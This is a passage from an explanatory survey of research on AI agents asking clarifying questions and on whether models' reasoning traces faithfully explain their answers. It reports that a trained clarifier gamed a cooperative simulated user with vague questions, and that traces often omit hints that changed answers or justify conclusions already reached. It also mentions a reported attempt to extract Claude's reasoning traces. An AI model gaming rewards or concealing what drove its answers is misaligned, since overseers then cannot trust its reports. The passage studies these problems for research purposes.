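*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) uses a score that combines task performance, efficiency and engagement, and includes writing tasks with real users. The efficiency part discourages needless questions, because each one lengthens the conversation. The engagement part could encourage them if a chatty assistant scores well on it.

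M R and colleagues applied the same principle to image generation. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid 1 to 15 details from each, and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. An assistant built on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, questioned a simulated user who had the full description, then wrote its own description for the image generator. Its reward was the share of hidden details that its description included.

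For each request, the assistant held 32 separate conversations during training, and the researchers scored each one relative to the group's average. Details the assistant can guess without asking turn up in most of the 32 descriptions and raise the average too, so they add almost nothing to the reward, which comes mainly from questions that recover something the other conversations missed.

The untrained assistant recovered 27.7 percent of the hidden details when it could ask one question per detail, and the trained assistant recovered 78.2 percent. Without questions, they recovered 14.8 and 13.6 percent respectively, so the training improved the assistant's questions rather than its guesses.

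Training helped much less with deciding when to stop. When the trained assistant could choose how many questions to ask, up to twice the number of hidden details, it stopped too soon and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less, depending on the conditions. This is unsurprising, since the number of questions was fixed in advance during training, so the assistant never practised deciding whether to ask. The reward also didn't penalise effort, and the trained assistant's questions were 22 to 37 words longer than the untrained one's.

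### Rewarding the question itself

Researchers can also reward each question directly, without waiting to see how the conversation ends. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* does this with a small separate model, the clarifier, which works beside an agent that handles shop orders and airline bookings. After each of the agent's tool calls, the clarifier either stays silent or asks the user one question. The reward is

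R = (1/L) × [log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)]

where G is a written statement of the user's true goal, L is its length in tokens (words or pieces of words), x is the record so far, Q is the question and A is the user's answer. P is the probability that the model gives to the goal statement. A question scores well if the answer makes the true goal easier to predict.

In one example, a customer wants to exchange black sneakers for grey leather ones and pay with a gift card. Asking whether the customer still wants the grey sneakers scores −0.05, because the answer repeats what the record already shows. Asking how the customer wants to pay scores 0.65, because the answer makes each token of the goal about 1.9 times as likely on average. Asking nothing scores 0, so the clarifier does better to stay silent than to ask for needless confirmation.

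In early trials, the clarifier learned to repeat vague questions such as "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" These earned high scores because the simulated user was cooperative and responded by revealing the next part of the goal. The researchers replaced it with a strict simulated user that answers vague questions with "No, that's all", so the clarifier had to learn to ask for particular facts.

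After that change, *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* reports that the trained clarifier raised average success across five agents from 23.6 to 27.3 percent, with 1.2 questions per task. With one of these agents, the untrained clarifier had asked 4.2 questions per task and slightly lowered the success rate. Training reduced this to 1.3 questions and raised success from 14.9 to 17.8 percent. The gains are small in absolute terms, and the airline test had only 50 tasks. But the same agent reached only 18 percent success even when it was given the user's full intentions at the start, so asking questions could have helped little more.

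The researchers also tried a more obvious reward, in which another language model graded the quality of the questions. Average success was 13.2 percent with the resulting clarifier and 15.4 percent with no clarifier, so questions that a judge rates highly evidently don't always help.

Better questions can still come too late. One customer wanted a cabin upgrade for "up to $600", and the clarifier rightly asked whether that limit covered the upgrade alone or the whole trip. But the clarifier could step in only after a tool call, so the agent had already bought the upgrade.

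Trinh and colleagues used a simpler reward to train Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on tasks with planted gaps from their benchmark, HiL-Bench. Each question that targeted a gap earned 0.3, and each irrelevant or repeated question lost 0.1. At the end of the task, the model also earned a bonus equal to the fraction of gaps it had resolved. For example, if a task has four gaps and the model asks five questions, of which three resolve a gap each and two are irrelevant, its reward is 3 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 + 0.75 = 1.45.

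In *HiL-Bench*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) trained one version of a model on database tasks and another on software tasks, with 120 tasks for training and 30 for testing in each field. Ask-F1, which combines the precision of the questions with the share of gaps resolved, rose by 28 percentage points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks. The share of tasks solved also rose, although the reward didn't depend on solving them. The version trained only on database tasks also asked better questions on software tasks, and the version trained only on software tasks asked better questions on database tasks, with smaller gains.

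Trinh and colleagues infer from this transfer that the model learned to detect uncertainty it could not resolve alone. That is possible, but every HiL-Bench task has gaps, so a model that simply learned to ask several specific questions each time would also improve in both fields. Training on a mixture of complete and incomplete tasks would help show which explanation is right.

The reward also penalizes poor questions only lightly. In a task with four gaps, a useful question adds 0.3 plus 0.25 for coverage, and a useless one subtracts 0.1. Asking therefore raises the expected reward whenever the chance of finding a new gap is above 0.1/0.65, or about 15 percent. An agent that asks 20 questions to resolve all four gaps scores 0.6, while one that asks nothing scores 0, though few managers would prefer the first agent.

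Newer commercial models score higher on the Scale Labs list, which suggests that leading models can learn to ask, but the scores don't show which kind of training produced the improvement.

### Cost, simulated users and needless questions

REVOIR needs no training but takes a lot of computation at every turn. If it generates five readings and five questions, and simulates one reply for each combination, it has to produce and assess 25 replies before asking anything. That is reasonable before booking a hotel but excessive before naming a file. Matsnev's prompt adds only a few sentences to each step. Training takes a lot of computation up front but little afterwards. M R and colleagues trained for up to 300 rounds of 256 conversations each, or 76,800 in total. No research group could recruit people for that many, so this kind of training depends on simulated users.

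REVOIR depends less on simulated users. It simulates the user's replies to choose a question, so a bad simulation leads to a poor question, but the real user's answer then corrects its beliefs. A trained model keeps whatever habits were rewarded with its simulated user, as the vague questions showed. More realistic simulation doesn't always help. M R and colleagues trained a second assistant with simulated users who could lose patience and stop answering, and it did no better with impatient users than the assistant trained on patient ones.

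The methods also differ in how they treat questions the agent could have answered by searching. The clarifier's instructions forbid it to ask for anything the tools can retrieve. Trinh and colleagues' reward subtracts 0.1 for such a question because it targets no planted gap. REVOIR has no comparable protection because it weighs asking against acting but doesn't consider searching. It could therefore ask the manager about quarters when it could easily check last year's report. Matsnev's prompt carries a similar risk because the agent must rate the request before choosing its next action, and at the first step it has not yet looked at anything.

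Penalizing user effort, as REVOIR does, is the most direct way to discourage needless questions, but someone has to decide how large the penalty should be. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the user set it, which suits people who know how much interruption they will tolerate. Simulated users can't be used to find the right value.

M R and colleagues tested their trained assistant with real people in a study of 76 participants and 456 sessions. In each session, a participant looked at a photograph, described it to the assistant and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. The trained assistant's images matched the photographs better than the untrained assistant's, and took fewer questions and less time. This shows that questions learned from a simulated user can be more useful to real people, even when they answer fewer of them. Because the participants decided when to stop,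 the lower number of questions doesn't show that the assistant had learned when to stop asking.

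## What happens when assistants question real people

The participants in M R and colleagues' study could see the photograph they were describing, so they could answer almost anything the assistant asked. Someone who asks for a letter, or for advice about a headache, may be much less sure which details matter. A question might help them work out what they want, or they might answer it poorly.

### Questions before a one-page document

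In *Follow-Up Questions Improve Generative AI Output and User Experience*, a University of Hawaii dissertation, Tix (2024) tested follow-up questions on people who wanted a one-page document. Participants typed a request into a web program, and a language model asked them questions before it wrote anything. The program then produced two documents, one from the request plus the questions and answers and one from the request alone, and each participant chose between them. Since the same person judged both documents for the same request, differences between people or tasks can't explain the result.

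Tix ran a pilot and then a larger study with several models, and found that asking users questions clearly improved both the documents and the experience of using the program. Asking helped more with stronger models, particularly GPT-4, and helped some users more than others.

Participants got more out of open-ended or thought-provoking questions, and out of questions that offered a new angle on the request, than out of questions that simply collected details. This suggests a weakness in tests such as HiL-Bench, and in training methods, where the simulated user rejects broad questions. A simulated user has a fixed goal from the start, whereas a person who asks for a cover letter may still be deciding what they want. An applicant asked "What should the employer remember about you?" would have to work out an answer, which could change the whole letter.

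The comparison shows that the answers had some value, but not that they were worth the effort of giving them. Participants had already dealt with the questions when they saw the two documents, so they could prefer a slightly better document even if they wouldn't have spent five minutes to get it. Answering may also have changed what people wanted, in which case they judged the document based on their original request by preferences they didn't have when they wrote that request. The human trial of *CollabLLM* did measure time, and its 201 participants spent about 10 percent less time with the trained assistant.

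### Medical advice and what people leave out

A model that does well when given all the facts can still fail if it leaves the user to decide which facts to mention. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an Oxford-led randomised study with 1,298 people and ten medical scenarios. Participants had to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three chatbots, built on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever source they liked.

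| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure.

Missing information explains only part of the 60-point gap in naming conditions. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds of the conversations or slightly more, so about 25 points of the gap arose because the model lacked the necessary details or failed to use them. The other 35 or so arose because participants left a relevant condition out of their final answer after the model had named it, often among several possibilities.

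On these rough figures, better questions could have recovered at most about 25 points directly. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues examined closely, the participant's first message contained only part of the relevant information. A doctor, or a program like MYCIN, would have asked about the rest. Helping people choose among the conditions a chatbot lists is a different problem, and asking them more questions may not help much.

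The participants were acting out a scenario, so they may have been less thorough than worried patients. The models also date from 2024. These limitations matter less for the comparison with simulated patients. Bean and colleagues also had language models play the patients, and those conversations didn't predict the failures that occurred with people. Simulated patients tend to report their symptoms in an orderly way and read the whole reply.

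### When Claude Code stops to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studies people doing their ordinary work, rather than trial participants who have agreed to be questioned. It analyses about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from late 2025 and early 2026. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the sessions, so Claude itself rated each task's complexity and worked out why the agent had stopped.

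Claude Code asked for clarification more often as tasks became harder, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Anthropic's discussion of the results states this comparison explicitly. *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), on the blog gu-log, makes a different comparison, reporting that on the most complex tasks Claude asked questions more than twice as often as humans interrupted it. On interruptions, Anthropic's discussion states that Claude asks more often than people interrupt, and that Claude's stops increase faster as complexity rises.

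One of the two claims can be true without the other. A turn here is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop. If Claude asked in 4 percent of simple turns and 10 percent of complex ones, the comparison with simple tasks would hold, but the comparison with interruptions would hold only if people interrupted fewer than 5 percent of the complex turns.

Anthropic interprets the increase as a sign that Claude is somewhat calibrated about its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments. The warning deserves more weight than this interpretation, because an agent with no sense of its own uncertainty could produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent stopped at random after 2 percent of its actions. It would stop at least once in about 10 percent of five-action tasks and 64 percent of fifty-action tasks, only because longer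 tasks give it more chances to stop.

The reasons for stopping are more informative. These are the most common ones, as Claude classified them:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
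| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to carry on alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Most of the tests with simulated users concentrate on vague requests, but these accounted for about one in eight of Claude's stops. A third of the stops were for test results, diagnostic information or credentials. Claude might have found some of these by looking harder, but it can't guess a password, and stopping to ask for one takes little judgment.

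The largest group, offers of a choice, is also the hardest to assess. Some of these questions resemble the sales agent's choice between the live database and last night's export. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that people typically make most of the decisions about what to do and Claude makes most of the decisions about how to do it. A choice between approaches can be either kind of decision. Whether to patch an old module or rewrite it determines how much new code the user will have to review and maintain. Most users would rather not be asked to choose between two equivalent ways of sorting a list. Both questions would count towards the 35 percent.

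Anthropic acknowledges that product features may also influence how often Claude stops. One example is Plan Mode, a setting in Claude Code that makes it propose a plan before it changes anything. Anthropic also trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks.

The interruptions are the closest thing to a count of the questions Claude should have asked. When a user interrupts to supply missing context, Claude may have guessed when it could have asked. But the 32 percent also includes ordinary mistakes that no question would have prevented, and it excludes wrong guesses the user didn't notice.

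### Approving each step or watching the work

By default, Claude Code also asks for approval before it runs a command or modifies a file, and these requests don't depend on the model's judgment. Users can switch them off, which Anthropic calls full auto-approval. The model can still stop to ask its own questions.

People use full auto-approval more as they gain experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used it in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and those with about 750 used it in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for users with around 10 sessions. That rate is nearly double, but the increase is only four interruptions per hundred turns. By that count, The Decoder, a technology news site, is fair in saying that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

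Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise. Beginners check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run, watch, and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, experienced users give up very little oversight while approving far fewer actions one by one.

Fatigue could also lead people to stop approving actions one by one. Anthropic's engineers write in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that constant prompts lead to "approval fatigue" and people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Once a user approves nearly every request unread, the prompts provide almost no protection, so little is lost by turning them off. That user may be right to turn them off and still be less protected than a beginner who reads every prompt.

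The rise in interruptions suggests that fatigue isn't the whole explanation, since users who had stopped paying attention would have no reason to interrupt more. But it doesn't prove that experienced users are more vigilant. Someone who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, while someone on full auto-approval can only interrupt, so some of the increase may come from people interrupting where they used to refuse. To tell these explanations apart, one would need to know how often beginners refuse an action and how often people interrupt in sessions that run on full auto-approval.

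The users also differ in ways unrelated to learning. The data on experience come from people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. These users may have wanted more automation from the beginning. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that part of the shift in approvals may come from people adjusting a cautious default to suit their preferences.

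Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on the hardest internal tasks doubled. It would be reasonable for them to trust an agent that had improved that much.

Anthropic also examined almost a million actions that agents took through its API, the service other companies use to build on its models. It found some human involvement in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67 percent on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. People would probably check the compiler more closely than the edit if checking took no effort, but writing a compiler takes so many steps that approving each one is hardly practical.

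Only 0.8 percent of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A person who approved 1,000 actions one at a time would see about eight prompts for irreversible steps. By the confirmation rule, most of the other 992 aren't worth a prompt unless the loss from a mistake is large for some other reason. Anthropic recommends against laws or rules that require a person to approve every action, arguing that they would add friction without necessarily making anything safer. The company sells the agent and gains from less friction. Still, the figures support skipping approval for most actions, though not for the irreversible ones.

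Users who find permission prompts tiresome have been able to avoid them by running the agent in a sandbox, an enclosed environment where it can't do serious damage, or by setting a flag that disables every prompt. Anthropic's engineers describe the sandbox as safe but laborious to maintain, since each new capability needs configuring, and the flag as unsafe in most situations.

### One person and several agents

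When an agent no longer needs approval for each step, its user is free to start another. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found that more than 10 percent of people who use Codex, OpenAI's coding and work agent, manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. But fewer than 1 percent of OpenAI's active individual users had used Codex in the preceding 28 days, compared with 17.3 percent of users with organisational accounts.

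The tasks are also getting longer. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual Codex users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. A wrong guess early in such a task can waste far more work than a wrong guess in a quick edit.

Johnston and colleagues also found that 26.6 percent of users rely on skills, which are reusable instructions for complex workflows. A skill can answer questions that agents would otherwise ask. For example, a sales team could specify once, for every agent that uses the skill, that its quarters follow the fiscal year. This saves users more effort than better-worded questions would, as long as someone keeps the skill up to date.

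The fullest account of what it is like to supervise many agents is *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, the company's study of its own workforce (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). By August 2026, the agents that employees ran interactively worked six hours for every hour the employees did. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention now limits what the agents produce. One employee described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

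Quiroz-Gutierrez also reports the study's finding that agents spent 80 percent of the elapsed time in sessions waiting for human input. Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales* describes this as time spent waiting for new instructions, which includes time after an agent has finished its job, so the figure by itself doesn't show that agents ask too many questions. If an agent works for two minutes and its user then spends eight minutes reading the result and deciding what to do next, the agent waits 80 percent of the time without asking any questions.

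A waiting agent isn't necessarily a loss, either. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (2026), the software engineer Lorin Hochstein points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. That depends on how much a delay would hurt the business, which might be a lot for a broken website and almost nothing for a report due next week.

The amount of reading is a more serious problem. Hochstein relays the study's estimates of how long employees would need to read everything their agents write in a week, at 250 words a minute. Marketing and communications staff would need 12 hours, legal and policy staff 26, and finance staff 43, which is more than a normal working week. Engineers and researchers would need 424 hours, and a week has only 168, so they can't be reading most of it. An assumption stated somewhere in that much text gives almost no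 protection, even if the agent reports it accurately. When people can't read everything, a question that halts the work has an advantage over a note because someone has to see it.

A question has that advantage only while it stands out from the others. One engineer told the researchers that dealing with the agents was like looking after several children who sound equally alarmed whether they want a juice box opened or have cut a finger. Hochstein attributes this to a limitation of automation that engineers have long known about. Agents need information about what a person is doing and trying to achieve to judge when to interrupt, and these agents have very little. A coding agent may detect that its work has stalled, but not that its user is repairing a failed server.

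The researchers count building tools to sort these requests as "meta-work", along with writing specifications for agents and monitoring them. Meta-work rose from 10 to 22 percent of employees' interactive Claude sessions, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Infobae's *Anthropic redujo a la mitad la contratación de empleados jóvenes* (2026) reports that 20 percent of staff surveyed in April 2026 said their work had moved from doing tasks to managing Claudes. Anthropic's staff build the models they use and are under pressure to use them, so these figures don't describe the average office, though they may be an early sign of what other workplaces will see. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reports similar strain outside Anthropic, with a growing number of heavy users feeling mentally fried from supervising several fast-moving agents at once.

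The central coordination that Wang and colleagues propose should help most in these conditions. They tested it with procurement agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol and a program playing the manager. When the manager was available only a quarter of the time and searching the records was expensive, the coordinated agents searched 3.6 times and asked 3.0 questions for every four tasks. Agents that ignored one another never searched and asked four questions. Coordination lowered the total cost by 11 percent on average, though the saving varied widely between sets of tasks. It made little difference when the manager was always available.

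Wang and colleagues note that real people, unlike the manager in their model, often sit down for a session, answer several questions together and stay available for a while. Agents would then benefit from having their questions ready when the session starts, which is a different skill from deciding whether a question is worth asking.

### Frequent questions at work, rare ones in tests

On benchmarks, models ask too few questions, which doesn't fit the picture of agents constantly demanding attention. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked for clarification an average of 0.29 times per task on one test of ambiguous coding tasks, according to the blog post *ClarifyCodeBench and the Clarification Gap* (2026).

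Much of the conflict comes from counting different things. Suppose Claude Code stopped to ask in one turn out of ten, a rate invented for illustration, and a session lasted twenty turns. The user would face two stops per session, or eight across four sessions. If 13 percent of the stops were about vague requests, as in Anthropic's table, each session would contain only 0.26 of them, about the same as the benchmark's figure. A user can therefore feel interrupted too often by an agent that seldom asks what a request meant.

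The conditions differ as well. A benchmark normally includes the files and access the model needs, so the model has no reason to ask for credentials. Benchmark tasks also come one at a time, whereas a developer may return to the same project for weeks and leave more unsaid because the files already contain it. Johnston and colleagues cite SWE-chat, a collection of real coding sessions, which shows that people correct coding agents frequently and that real use often looks unlike the benchmarks. Those corrections suggest that agents still guess wrongly quite often in real use, however many questions they ask.

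The logs can't show whether any particular question was needed. If an agent asks the sales manager about quarters and gets the reply "fiscal", the log looks the same whether the agent would otherwise have chosen calendar quarters or fiscal ones. Benchmark designers can tell the difference because they removed the fact themselves. The logs also don't show when an agent failed to ask a question it should have asked, unless the user noticed the mistake and complained. The Claude Code figures cover a single company's product and mostly software work, where people can test the result quickly. A lawyer or an accountant might take much longer to find out that an agent had guessed.

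Developers could easily fill part of this gap. An agent could record its best guess before each question, without showing it to the user, and the developer could later compare the guesses with the answers. If 95 percent of the guesses matched, most of the questions changed nothing, though the other 5 percent might have prevented enough damage to justify asking all of the questions.

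## How models explain their reasoning, and tests of whether the explanations are true

A record of an agent's guesses would show what it was about to do, but not why. To learn why, the user depends on text that the model writes before or after its answer.

### Where the explanations come from

A reasoning trace is ordinary text. The blog post *what is reasoning* explains that developers train the model to write its thinking into a scratchpad before it writes the answer. In gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, special markers open an "analysis" channel for the reasoning and a "final" channel for the answer. Software detects the markers and sends the two parts to different places. A language model chooses each word based on all the text so far, so the trace can influence the answer. But that text also includes the original question, so the model can answer without relying on the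 trace.

Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking* says that a different model summarizes Claude's reasoning trace and that Claude never receives the summary. A user who asks Claude about a sentence in the summary is therefore asking about text that Claude neither wrote nor read.

When a user asks a model to explain an earlier answer, the model writes the explanation from the conversation, which may no longer include the reasoning trace. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* shows a conversation in which the system keeps the messages and replies from one turn to the next but discards the reasoning. If the sales manager then asked "Why fiscal quarters?", the model would have to work out a likely reason from its table. Anthropic's system sends developers an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which they return with the next message. Claude may therefore still have the reasoning, but its reply could give a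 different reason.

A trace can also justify an answer that the model has already settled on, even though the trace appears before the answer. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this post-hoc reasoning. Two experts labelled more than 1,000 traces from four models and judged over 300 unfaithful. About 42 percent of the unfaithful traces showed post-hoc reasoning, and most of the rest had gaps, contradictions or irrelevant steps. The experts could not observe the models' inner workings, so they relied on visible signs such as skipped steps. They would probably have judged a post-hoc trace faithful if it had no such signs.

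### What the main products show

Developers who build on Claude can't get the raw trace under any setting. With current models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, they get a summary only if they request one. Anthropic may also refuse a request that tries to make one of these models write out its internal reasoning in the answer. OpenAI's guide, written for GPT-5.5, similarly offers no raw trace and a summary only on request. In its example, a developer asks for the capital of France and gets a six-word answer with a summary of more than 70 words, which describes the model considering, among other things, a mention of the city's charm. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes an encrypted record of the reasoning and a summary that may be empty.

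Raw traces are easier to get from models with downloadable weights. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI asks services that run the model to return the trace by default. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet also returned its full thinking, but the Claude 4 models return a summary instead, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*.

When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, it explained why it hid the model's reasoning trace from users. *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, by Willison, quotes the company as weighing user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the trace. OpenAI also did not want users to see reasoning that it had not trained to follow its content rules. Willison, who builds software on such models, was unhappy with the decision and interprets "competitive advantage" as stopping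 rivals from training on the traces.

Anthropic's guide gives "preventing misuse" as the reason. Copying is one plausible kind of misuse. Anthropic's *detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reports that Moonshot, a Chinese AI lab, tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. Distillation means training one model on another's output, and traces are valuable for it because they show how to reach an answer.

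Outside researchers also can't check hidden traces, so most of the evidence on whether traces are true comes from open models or older closed ones.

### Exploring a trace

Even a full trace is hard to use. One small DeepSeek model writes more than 15,000 tokens on average for a mathematical question, according to *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025). The paper introduces an interface of the same name that divides a trace from DeepSeek-R1 into numbered steps. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sorts the steps into four phases (defining the problem, finding a first solution, checking it and giving the final answer) and writes a short summary of each.

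The user can view the phases as blocks that expand when clicked, or as a timeline on which longer phases take up more room. Both views let the user reach the original sentences. In one trace, the model works out how much more money a girl needs to buy a $100 wallet. It reaches the answer, $5, quite early, then redoes the sums, rereads the wording and sets up an equation, getting $5 each time. ReTrace groups all this checking into one phase, which the user can skip or open.

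In a study, 18 participants each used both ReTrace views and the plain text. They understood the reasoning more accurately with ReTrace than with the plain text, and found it less effort. Felder and colleagues do not claim that the trace matches what the model computed. Gemini could also mislabel a step or summarize it badly, but a ReTrace user can click through to the original and see the mistake, while a user who gets only a product's summary has no original to check.

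ReTrace displays finished reasoning but doesn't let users change it. The simplest way to steer an agent is still to interrupt it. Anthropic is testing a setting that helps with this by returning short updates between the agent's actions. An update might say that the agent has confirmed the cause of a fault and is about to edit a file. Developers can't steer Claude by rewriting its trace, because they have to return the encrypted copy unchanged, and Anthropic's system ignores any text they add to a hidden block. With an open model, anyone can edit the trace and let the model continue from there.

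### The hint test

If researchers plant a reason for an answer, they can check whether the reasoning trace reports it. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 by adding misleading features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The features changed the models' answers, but the models did not mention them in their reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent.

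Young ran the test on 12 open models with 498 multiple-choice questions. For each question, the test has four steps:

1. Ask the model the question without a hint and record its answer.
2. Pick one of the wrong answers at random, add a hint that points to it, and ask again.
3. Count the case as influenced if the answer has changed and the new answer is the hinted one.
4. In the influenced cases, check whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

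The result is a simple proportion:

acknowledgement rate = influenced cases in which the trace acknowledges the hint / all influenced cases

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with and without a hint. It gives the same answer both times on 60, switches to the hinted answer on 30 and switches to some other answer on 10. If the trace acknowledges the hint in 21 of those 30 cases, the acknowledgment rate is 21/30, or 70 percent. The other 70 questions don't count because there is no sign that the hint worked.

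Young's five text hints were a Stanford professor's opinion, a statement that the model had chosen the answer in an earlier conversation, an answer key in what looked like the question's metadata, a note about which answer the automatic grader expected, and an answer supposedly obtained by unauthorized access. The sixth hint only moved the target answer to first place, and Young left it out of the main figures. Models switched to the answer given in the text hints in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4, used as a judge, classified 7,161 of those traces, or 69.7 percent, as acknowledging the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

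Model size did not explain the range. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think both have 32 billion parameters, but QwQ acknowledged 56.3 percent of the hints and OLMo 81.0 percent. Young attributes such differences mainly to training and model family. That is plausible, but the 12 models differ in too many ways to tell which part of the training is responsible.

When a hint influenced their answer, models acknowledged it in 79.4 percent of cases if it was the answer from unauthorized access, 53.9 percent if it was the professor's opinion and 35.5 percent if it was their own supposed earlier answer. The two lower figures matter more for ordinary users, because few people give a model answers obtained without authorization, but many mention what they or their boss already believe. If the sales manager remarked that the board "usually likes fiscal quarters", the remark could determine the agent's choice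 without appearing in its trace.

However, the test assumes that the hint caused every switch to the hinted answer. A model that is almost equally likely to give either of two answers may switch after any change in the wording, and then the trace omits no real influence by leaving the hint out. These chance switches would most distort the figure for the hint that gives a supposed earlier answer, because it had the fewest cases counted as influenced, 650.

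Young also searched the traces and the final answers separately for words connected with the hint. On average, the words appeared in about 87.5 percent of the traces but in only 28.6 percent of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the larger version of gpt-oss, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress acknowledgement of the hint, but they may just have been brief, since the prompt told them to select exactly one answer. In either case, someone who read only the final answer would usually not have learned about the hint.

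### One set of traces, three scores

Young's figure of 74.8 percent for DeepSeek-R1 is nearly twice the one Chen and colleagues reported. Young's hints were more explicit, which may explain some of the gap. The model may also have changed between the studies, and the judges may have applied different standards. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) tested how much the judge matters by scoring the same 10,276 cases in three ways.

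A search for telltale phrases found an acknowledgement in 74.4 percent of the traces. The rate rose to 82.6 percent when a panel of three language models checked the traces where the search had found nothing. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the answer depended on the hint, the rate was 69.7 percent. The table compares the last two methods.

| Cases | Phrase search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
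|---|---|---|
| All hints, all models | 82.6% | 69.7% |
| Professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Answer key in metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Grader's expected answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Unauthorized access | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, all hints | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, all hints | 71.9% | 81.0% |

Qwen3.5-27B comes first of the 12 models by one method and seventh by the other. OLMo-3.1-32B moves from ninth to third.

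The phrase search and Claude Sonnet 4 disagree most about traces involving the professor's opinion. For example, a trace might note that the professor chose B, work through the chemistry and arrive at B. The phrase search accepts this trace because it mentions the professor's choice, but Sonnet may conclude that the written argument rests on the chemistry and that the professor's opinion is an aside. There were 883 traces that only the phrase search accepted and two that only Sonnet accepted.

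Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, shows how little the two methods have in common here. It compares the observed agreement, p, with the agreement e that two judges would reach by chance at the same overall rates:

κ = (p − e) / (1 − e)

The methods agreed on 56.5 percent of the professor cases, but they would agree on 53.7 percent by chance. That includes the 0.973 × 0.539 = 52.4 percent they would both accept and the 0.027 × 0.461 = 1.2 percent they would both reject. Kappa is therefore (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) = 0.06, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

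Which standard is better depends on the purpose. A mention of the professor's opinion is enough for someone watching for outside influence to start investigating, but someone who wants to know why the model chose B needs to know whether that opinion decided the answer. Young compared the automatic judges with each other, not with human labels, so the study can't show which judge made fewer mistakes.

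The rate also doesn't measure how often hints sway a model. By Sonnet's standard, Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged a far larger share of the hints that changed its answer than Seed-1.6-Flash did. But hints changed Qwen's answer 1,308 times and Seed's 612 times, so Qwen failed to acknowledge about 415 hints and Seed about 369. A person relying on the answers might reasonably prefer Seed, despite its lower rate.

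### Removing steps

Researchers can also test an explanation without planting a hint, by removing or changing the written steps. If those steps produce the answer, this should affect it. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it and paraphrased it. They found that the answers depended on the reasoning much more for some tasks than for others.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, ran a version of the test on 16 models. They removed one sentence of reasoning at a time and recorded how often the answer changed, which they call necessity. They also presented each sentence alone and recorded how often the model still gave the same answer, which they call sufficiency. Their combined score is

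necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

A score near 1 means that every step matters and no step is enough alone. These are the results for four models on judging whether film reviews are positive and on school mathematics:

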